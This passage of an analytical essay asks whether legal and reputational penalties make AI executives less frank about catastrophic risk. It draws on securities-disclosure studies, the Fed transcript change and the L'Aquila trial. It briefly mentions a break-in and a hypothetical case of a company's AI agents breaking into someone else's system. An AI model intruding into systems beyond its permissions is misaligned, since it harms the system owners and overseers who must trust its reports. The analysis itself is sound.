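The cause is clearest in Hinton's case because he explained his decision himself. The softer forecasts about jobs have at least three plausible causes. Only the subscribers treated expressions of agreement as binding commitments, and their suit came too late to have caused any of the retreats before September 2026.

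None of these penalties clearly explains the main retreat from frank talk about catastrophic risk, Altman's guarded period from about May 2025 to July 2026. When he told lawmakers in May 2025 that requiring government approval would be disastrous, an administration that opposed AI regulation had been in office for less than four months. OpenAI was raising enormous sums from investors, and critics had been quoting his "lights out for all of us" remark for more than two years. He may also have become less worried.

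These explanations make slightly different predictions. If Altman feared being quoted, he should have grown more careful gradually from 2023, as critics collected more of his remarks. If his motives were political, he should have changed course around the November 2024 election. There are too few published quotations to show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. Musk and Hassabis had also made alarming remarks on the record, and neither became noticeably more guarded, so being quoted was evidently not enough by itself to stop a leader from speaking frankly.

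His return to franker language in July 2026 doesn't show what had held him back before. By then critics had more of his words to quote, the administration still opposed strict regulation, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. He spoke just after the Hugging Face break-in, an incident large enough to outweigh his earlier reasons for caution, whatever they were. OpenAI's internal emails from 2025 might show what his advisers feared, and the states now suing the company could demand those emails.

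## What company disclosure law shows about liability and candor

The evidence on AI executives covers too few people, under too many pressures at once, to isolate the effect of a single penalty. Accounting researchers have much better data on ordinary company managers. Managers at thousands of companies have regularly had to choose whether to tell investors what profits to expect, and courts and legislatures have changed the risk of a lawsuit over that choice at known dates. Studies of these changes have produced conflicting findings on whether liability makes managers say less.

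### Managers who spoke more when suits became harder

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 makers of computer hardware, software and drugs before and after a 1995 Act created a safe harbor for forecasts. After the Act passed, more of these companies forecast their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had been at greater risk of a suit, as one would expect if fear of suits had been holding them back. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, although critics had predicted that the new protection would let executives exaggerate.

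Stanford Business School (1998) described an earlier version of the study, covering 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the increase came from good news about the more distant future and bad news about the near future. Companies also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges.

The study has no comparison group of companies unaffected by the Act, so other changes affecting technology companies between 1994 and 1996 could have contributed. Comparing companies by lawsuit risk helps, but those most exposed to suits may also have had the most to tell investors.

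*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined 827 class actions, suits brought on behalf of many shareholders at once, filed between 1996 and 2005 over companies' disclosures. After a suit, a company was less likely to hold an earnings call or issue a forecast. The forecasts it did issue covered a shorter period ahead and were less likely to contain numbers, and any numbers came in wider ranges. Later results surprised investors more. The forecasts were as accurate as before, so managers hadn't simply lost the ability to predict.

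This is the closest thing in these studies to lawyered speech, and it happened when the safe harbor was already in force. A commentary in the same journal, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepted that sued companies disclosed less but questioned what that showed. One difficulty is that shareholders usually sue after the share price has fallen, and a company in trouble may have other reasons to say little. Rogers and Van Buskirk allowed for some of these reasons, including a change of chief executive.

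The sued managers may have been right to say less. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015), companies that had said more in press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in court. Additional statements give the plaintiff's lawyers more to quote.

*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) uses changes in state law on derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before filing any such suit. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members are typically defendants. The paper compares companies incorporated in states that had adopted the requirement with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after the change.

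The forecast data covered 30,873 company-years from 1998 to 2007. The measure of forecasting rose by 12 percent, which for an average company meant about 29 percent more forecasts. Managers' discussion of results in annual reports grew almost 7 percent longer, and voluntary filings of company news rose almost 8 percent. Companies released more good news and more bad news, and their forecasts became more precise.

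The increase occurred mainly in industries where sales and profits were hard to predict. That fits the earlier hypothetical executive, who stopped making forecasts if half of them failed but continued if only one in ten did.

However, of the three studies, the one by Bourveau and his colleagues gives the least secure support for a chilling effect, because the state laws may not be a sound test. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Toynbee and three colleagues (2021) found no significant effect of the laws on the number of derivative suits from 1996 to 2015. If the laws didn't reduce the risk of a suit, they can't show how managers respond to a lower risk. The effects on disclosure also depended on small choices in the statistical model, and many of the outcomes the team studied had begun to change before the laws passed. Bourveau and his colleagues had checked for such early changes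 in disclosure and found none. They had also relied on another researcher's finding that the laws cut derivative suits by a third.

### Managers who spoke more because they feared a suit

Liability can also make managers speak sooner. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, argued that managers announce bad news early to avoid lawsuits. A manager who conceals falling sales until the quarterly results come out may face a suit from everyone who bought shares in the meantime. If the manager announces the news early, fewer people will have bought shares before learning of it. Bourveau and his colleagues cite later studies in which early disclosure of bad earnings news reduced the risk of a suit, but also an older one in which companies that disclosed more were sued more often.

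A year later, the same author described the opposite effect in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?* (Skinner, 1995), concluding that fear of liability often stops managers from issuing earnings forecasts. The two positions are compatible, because the same fear can lead a manager to warn quickly about this quarter's profits and refuse to predict next year's.

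The strongest evidence on this side is *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, unexpectedly made securities fraud suits harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs to plead facts strongly suggesting that managers had been "deliberately reckless." Ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. Class actions fell by 50 percent more in the Ninth Circuit than in the rest of the country.

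Houston and his colleagues matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones elsewhere and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the two groups had been about equally likely to issue a forecast in a given year, but after the ruling the western companies were about 6 percent less likely to do so. Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for companies elsewhere.

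In 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard that made suits in the Ninth Circuit easier again, and companies there became more likely to forecast. The dot-com crash of 2000, soon after the earlier ruling, might have made California's technology companies reluctant to forecast regardless of the courts, but it wouldn't explain the later increase. Nevada companies also forecast less after a 2001 state law reduced their exposure to suits.

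In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court barred shareholders who bought their shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues, 2019) found that the companies most affected by the ruling then disclosed less, whether the news was good or bad.

### Why the same fear has opposite effects

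Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between good and bad news. Suppose a manager has an optimistic forecast that is worth $1 million to him if he publishes it. The forecast has a 10 percent chance of proving wrong and leading to a suit that would cost him $20 million. His expected loss is $2 million, which is more than he would gain, so he doesn't publish. If a new law cuts the chance of a suit to 4 percent, his expected loss falls to $800,000 and he publishes.

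Now suppose he has bad news. Announcing it early would cost him $1 million, and concealing it carries the same 10 percent chance of a suit. Under the old law, concealment would cost him $2 million on average, so he announces the news. Under the new law, it would cost him only $800,000 on average, so he keeps quiet. The reform that led him to publish a cheerful forecast also leads him to withhold a warning from investors.

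The severity of bad news may matter too. In a theoretical model, Schantl and Wagenhofer found that the threat of lawsuits leads managers to disclose very bad news but withhold some mildly bad news. A law that reduces the threat would then lead them to disclose less of the very bad news and more of the mildly bad, so a researcher who counted all bad news together could find an increase, a decrease or no change.

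The distinction between good and bad news doesn't fully explain how liability affects disclosure. Bourveau and his colleagues found that companies disclosed more of both when suits became harder to bring, while Naughton and colleagues found that they disclosed less of both. The legal changes also differed in which kinds of conduct they made safer.

| Legal change | What became safer for managers | Voluntary disclosure afterwards |
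|---|---|---|
| 1995 safe harbor | Making a forecast that turns out wrong | Rose (Johnson and colleagues) |
| State laws on derivative suits, 1989 to 2005 | Mismanagement of many kinds, if the laws reduced suits at all | Rose (Bourveau and colleagues), or no reliable change (Toynbee) |
| Ninth Circuit ruling, 1999 | Misleading investors, by statement or by omission | Fell (Houston and colleagues) |
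| *Morrison*, 2010 | The same, toward people who bought shares abroad | Fell (Naughton and colleagues) |

The safe harbor specifically protected managers who spoke. The two court rulings also protected managers who withheld information investors needed, and so removed a reason to speak.

In *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023) compared a court case that made class actions less likely with the state laws on derivative suits. They confirmed that companies made voluntary disclosures less often after the court case and more often after the state laws. They noted that class actions for securities fraud concern disclosure, while derivative suits can concern almost any wrongdoing by managers. In their view, the state laws affected what investors knew mainly by changing how companies operated.

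### More words and better information

Boone and colleagues also measured information asymmetry, the advantage that better-informed people in the market have over others. It rose significantly after the state laws, even though companies were disclosing more often. After the court case, companies disclosed less often, but the asymmetry didn't change significantly. Counting forecasts can therefore give the wrong idea of how well informed investors are.

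*Does shareholder litigation affect the corporate information environment?* reaches a similar conclusion about the state laws. Share prices began to carry less information about individual companies because the companies changed how they invested, not because they hid more.

The Ninth Circuit ruling also had mixed effects. Companies in the circuit issued fewer forecasts, but Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that their financial disclosures became significantly easier to read than those of similar companies elsewhere. People who worry about chilling effects could fairly cite the improved readability, while those who want more accountability could cite the drop in forecasts.

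Legal caution may also outlast the threat that produced it. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) examines the cautions that companies attach to forecasts to qualify for the safe harbor. Companies at greater risk of a suit used more cautionary language, but they also updated it more from year to year and wrote it more readably, presumably because the safe harbor requires "meaningful" cautions. Companies added cautions when the risk rose but didn't remove them when it fell. If AI companies behave the same way, they would probably keep their disclaimers even if a critic promised to stop treating forecasts as pledges.

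### Measuring a scripted answer

Joshua Lee's *Can Investors Detect Managers' Lack of Spontaneity?* (2016) offers a way to detect guarded speech even when the speaker talks as much as before. On an earnings call, managers read a prepared presentation and then answer analysts' questions. Lee compared how managers used function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, in the two parts. People choose these words mostly without thinking, so a manager whose answers closely match the presentation in style is probably working from a script.

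Investors reacted badly to scripted answers, perhaps because a manager who sticks to a script could be hiding bad news. Lee advised listeners to notice when a speaker shifts from spontaneous to scripted answers, because the shift suggests a sensitive subject. He also conceded, in a release from the American Accounting Association, that a script may be the lesser evil for a manager who might otherwise reveal something damaging.

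A researcher could use the same method on AI executives by comparing Altman's interview answers from 2023, from his guarded period and from the summer of 2026 with OpenAI's official posts. It would work less well for Amodei because he publishes long essays under his own name, and a close match might only mean that he talks the way he writes. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its leaders will presumably hold earnings calls, and researchers will be able to test whether scripted answers about safety lower its share price.

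### From earnings to extinction

Much of the evidence that liability encourages disclosure depends on lawsuits over what companies failed to disclose. Critics who keep a file of executives' remarks have no equivalent to these lawsuits. Unless they also press silent companies for answers, they make only speaking riskier. The studies of the safe harbor and of sued companies are therefore a better guide to the effects of keeping such a file than the Ninth Circuit study, and both support the view that accountability chills speech.

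Halving the number of class actions changed behavior by about one forecast a year. A hostile column is far less expensive than a class action, so AI executives probably respond to it less. But a manager has a strong reason to keep investors informed, while an AI executive gains little from telling a podcast host the odds of disaster, so a smaller penalty could be enough to discourage frank talk.

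Investors can check an earnings forecast within months, but nobody may ever be able to check a warning of extinction. An executive who gives only the odds of catastrophe therefore has less reason to fear being proved wrong than a manager who forecasts next quarter's profits, unless listeners count each year without a catastrophe against him. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents is much more like an earnings forecast because it has a date. If the fear of being wrong affects AI executives as it seems to have affected managers who were sued, they will drop the dates first and keep talking about catastrophe in general. That would be a loss, because dated warnings are the ones listeners can learn from.

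Skinner's argument carries over best to incidents that have already happened. A company that learns its agents have broken into somebody else's system can expect the victim to find out, and an early admission will usually look better than a late one. The argument doesn't apply to a private fear about future models, because no outsider can discover that fear.

Warnings also seem less likely than reassurances to lead to shareholder lawsuits. The D&O Diary's *Use of optimistic language in public disclosure statements* (2012) describes research finding that companies sued by shareholders had generally used more optimistic language than companies that were not. California's case against OpenAI over its safety assurances follows this pattern. The research and the case both give lawyers a reason to cut optimistic statements before warnings.

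Company reports on environmental and social conduct may be the closest match to talk of catastrophic risk, since both are voluntary and hard to check. Lei, Shu and Thomas studied how these reports changed after *Morrison* reduced the threat of lawsuits. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, companies did not report more, but their tone became more optimistic. By analogy, AI executives with less to fear from their remarks might use that freedom to sound more reassuring.

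The effect on reports was stronger at foreign companies in countries with laxer attitudes toward environmental and social issues, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024). Lei, Shu and Thomas had expected this, because in stricter countries customers, employees and campaigners watch what companies promise, whether or not shareholders can sue.

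## What happened when central bankers and earthquake officials became answerable for their words

Researchers who study company forecasts can see only what managers chose to publish, not what they told colleagues and kept from investors. A record of private discussions does exist for the policymakers who set American interest rates, because Federal Reserve staff kept transcripts of their meetings for years without most of the policymakers knowing.

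### Transcripts the members didn't know about

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks all speak at meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, but only twelve of these 19 officials vote at any one time. From the 1970s the staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

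Greenspan had opposed publication. He told Congress that members needed to try out "half-thought-through" ideas on each other, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they expected it to be published.

Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning that outside events changed people's circumstances much as a researcher would in a trial. The committee hadn't asked for the change and most members hadn't expected it, so they had no reason to adjust their behavior beforehand. Researchers can also compare what members said when they thought no outsider would ever read it with what they said afterward. Interviews with AI executives don't allow this comparison, because the executives always knew the public was listening. The date of the change is slightly imprecise, since a few members had learned of the transcripts earlier and the Fed took time to decide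 formally about future meetings.

### Less disagreement with the chairman

At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members disagreed with him aloud less often after 1993 than before, even after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

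In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) report that voting members disagreed aloud 48 times in 325 opportunities (15 percent) from 1989 to 1992, and 27 times in 320 (8 percent) from 1994 to 1997.

Formal votes complicate this comparison. The Fed had always published them, so the new policy gave members no obvious reason to vote differently. Yet dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, a steeper drop than in spoken disagreement. Something besides the transcripts probably made members agree more, perhaps the economy or a change in who sat on the committee. Meade and Stasavage report that, after their adjustments, the transcripts still affected what members said but not how they voted. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well those adjustments account for whatever else changed.

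Members had been holding back in public even before 1993. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reports in corrected figures for 1989 to 1997 that voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 percent of the time but formally dissented in only 7.5 percent of votes. She suggests that some members saved their dissents for large disagreements, or thought too many would weaken the Fed.

Some of the frank talk may have moved to private meetings. Swank and his colleagues argue that experts who must deliberate in public will settle their differences privately beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the board's Monday meetings, held the day before the full committee met, as "a much truer give-and-take." The regional presidents did not attend. Governors' spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5, while the voting presidents' fell only from 31 to 22, which fits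 the theory. But President Clinton also appointed several new governors in those years, who may have agreed with Greenspan more.

### Fewer questions, more numbers

People can become more guarded in ways that a count of disagreements misses. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to analyze everything members said, looking for two effects. Prat's earlier model had predicted that agents could conform if their employer saw their choices. Other models predict that people will work harder when they know they are being watched.

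They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually from material they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they discuss what to do about interest rates, starting with Greenspan's proposal, and have to react to one another. The researchers counted words, questions, numbers and the times each member spoke. They also estimated how much of each member's speech dealt with each subject, using a topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together.

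A simple before-and-after comparison has several weaknesses. The economy changed, and so did fashions in economics. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some brief interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers had more of a reputation still to make. Their equation is

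*y* = *α* + *δ* + *ηE* + *φTE* + error.

Here *y* is a measure of a member's speech at a meeting, *α* is that member's usual level, and *δ* captures anything that affected everyone at the meeting. *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and *T* is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. The coefficient *φ* shows whether the link between experience and speech changed once members expected publication.

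For the count of numbers used in the economic discussion, *φ* was −0.21. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer therefore used about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more numbers per meeting after the change than before, which is about half the earlier average of 8.3. The table gives the main results as percentages of the averages before the change, for the 19 members serving at the time.

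| | All members | Newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Words, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Times a member spoke, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

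Members spoke less often but at greater length, and asked fewer questions. Meyer, who joined after the change, heard that presentations had once been more spontaneous, and he soon got into the habit of reading from written remarks. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effects, so newcomers' behavior had probably not already been shifting in this direction.

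The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. The 3.5 percent figure is a statistical estimate based on which topics a member raised. When Hansen and his colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's record of who actually disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

Greenspan was right that the debate would become more scripted, but it did not become vaguer. Speech vetted by lawyers tends to contain fewer numbers, as companies' forecasts did after shareholders sued them. Fed members used more numbers, probably because they faced a different penalty. A manager's numerical forecast can be used against him in a lawsuit, while a central banker who quotes data shows readers that he is well prepared. Many of the numbers were presumably also statistics about the economy's past, which later events could not contradict.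 If AI executives respond like the central bankers, they may prepare more test results for interviews and speculate less about what their next model could do.

### Whether the committee lost information

Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence to weigh the benefits of preparation against the loss from conformity. They adapted Google's method for ranking web pages, treating a member as influential if others, especially influential others, later took up the same topics. Newcomers' influence rose relative to that of veterans after the change. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

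Influence of this kind is an imperfect measure of information, because a newcomer who sticks to the usual topics will also seem to predict what others discuss next time. That objection applies less to influence within a single meeting, which the researchers measured from members' opening remarks on the economy. Newcomers' opening remarks had become less like their colleagues', yet the rest of the committee took up their topics somewhat more.

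A newer study also finds a net benefit, for a different reason. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 5,570 recommendations by 102 members between 1970 and 2008. After the change, disagreement with the chairman fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29 percent, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. The paper's model assumes that some members always know the right policy and the rest want to look as if they do. A member who usually prefers low rates, for example, has a reason to suppress that bias when outsiders can see his recommendation. Iaryczower and his colleagues estimate that this made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although they did worse in booms.

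A drop in disagreement need not mean that listeners have lost anything useful, because some of what members stopped saying may have been prejudice. But nobody can directly observe which recommendations were right, so the study's result depends on its model of what the economy needed. The study also found that once regional presidents expected publication, their recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely, perhaps because they were speaking partly to readers at home.

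The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of both secrecy and publication. Its rate-setters have typically debated freely on the first day of their meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. An AI company could similarly publish its reasons for releasing a model while keeping its researchers' earlier debate private.

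### The reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Members at the Fed had reason to worry about how anything they said would look in five years, while a court in Italy punished an official for something much narrower.

In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. After a stronger tremor on March 30, the head of the national Civil Protection Department ordered a meeting of the Major Risks Committee, an official panel of experts, for the next day. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the experts reportedly concluded that the tremors did not make a major earthquake more likely and that nobody needed to take action. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a reassuring television interview. On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

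Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, they argued that his reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. In a 943-page explanation of the ruling, the judge, Marco Billi, wrote that the defendants had taken part in a "media operation" in a "conscious and uncritical" way.

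The court found that the scientists had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake, but many people outside Italy thought it had jailed them for failing to predict one, which nobody can do. Mackinnon (2014) began a report for the news agency AFP with that mistaken description and gave the actual finding in the next paragraph. The journal Nature called the verdict "perverse" because it would make scientists less willing to give honest opinions, according to The Register (2014). Researchers who knew the case only from headlines could have been frightened by a rule that the court had not applied, and their fear would have harmed the public as much as if the rule were real.

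In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended, with no criminal record. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that residents waiting outside shouted "shame." A year later, Italy's highest court made the six acquittals final and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

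Lucy Jones, a seismologist who advised the US Geological Survey on reducing risk, agreed with the appeals court. She thought the scientists had given a technically correct analysis and that only the official who told the public not to worry deserved conviction. She added that seismologists should still take responsibility for how their findings are communicated.

Although the six experts were acquitted, the legal proceedings lasted about five years, and they faced prison sentences for two of those years. Schauer's theory predicts that such an ordeal will deter honest speakers even if the courts eventually clear them.

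### Whether punishing reassurance produces warnings

An official who has seen a colleague convicted for false reassurance will be slower to reassure the public. He might warn people instead, or he might say nothing.

Let *p* be the chance of a major earthquake, *R* the penalty for reassuring people before one, and *F* the penalty for raising a false alarm. An official who must choose between the two will prefer to warn only if

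*pR* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

If the chance is one in a hundred, *R* has to be more than 99 times *F*, because 99 warnings in a hundred would be false alarms. If nobody punishes silence, an official does better by saying nothing than by speaking. So to get warnings, the public must also penalize silence just as heavily.

The Italian prosecutors faulted the earthquake experts for staying silent. During the committee's meeting, its acting chairman asked the other experts about a theory that small tremors discharge energy, which would make a large earthquake less likely, and none of them replied. MirTesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, a reposted news report, quotes the prosecutor Romolo Como as asking, "Why didn't anyone object to this?" The defense argued that informing the public was the job of the civil protection officials. The acquittals left the experts with little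 legal reason to speak up the next time an official reassures people too confidently.

An official can also do better than a blanket warning by saying that a major earthquake is unlikely but possible, and that people in weak buildings may want to sleep elsewhere. Nobody could fairly call that a false reassurance or a false alarm, whether or not the earthquake came. A penalty for reassurance encourages such statements as long as courts can tell them apart from "don't worry."

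It is unclear how Italian scientists and agencies responded to the 2012 verdict. Nature predicted that it would discourage frank talk, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing official statements from before and after the verdict. Such a test should compare statements about similar groups of tremors. Agencies should have said less about the later tremors if the verdict silenced people, or given more precautionary advice and raised more false alarms if it pushed them toward warning.

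De Bernardinis's offense was to reassure people, so an Italian official's lawyer could safely recommend more warnings. California also accuses OpenAI of false reassurances in its lawsuit, but the state uses the company's old warnings as evidence too.

### How far the two cases apply to an interview

The Fed's members went from speaking privately to speaking on the record, whereas an AI executive giving an interview is already on the record and risks only that critics will remember his remarks. That risk probably affects what he says less than the Fed's change affected its members. Like Prat's model, the Fed studies apply better to a company's internal safety debates than to its executives' interviews.

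Fed members also had to give a view at every meeting, so they responded to publication by preparing more. A chief executive can decline an interview, and a study of only the interviews that took place would miss those refusals. On the other hand, newcomers at the Fed reacted most strongly, which suggests that leaders as well known as Altman and Amodei have less to prove and would change less than their junior colleagues.

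The officials' advice in L'Aquila differs from an executive's podcast remarks mainly in what listeners could do with it. A family in L'Aquila could decide that night whether to sleep outdoors, so prosecutors could argue that particular people died because they trusted an official. Someone who hears an executive say that AI will probably turn out well has no comparable decision to make, and a court would struggle to connect the remark to any harm. The connection would be easier to prove if an executive told a hospital that his company had tested a model for a dangerous fault, and the hospital installed the model for that reason.
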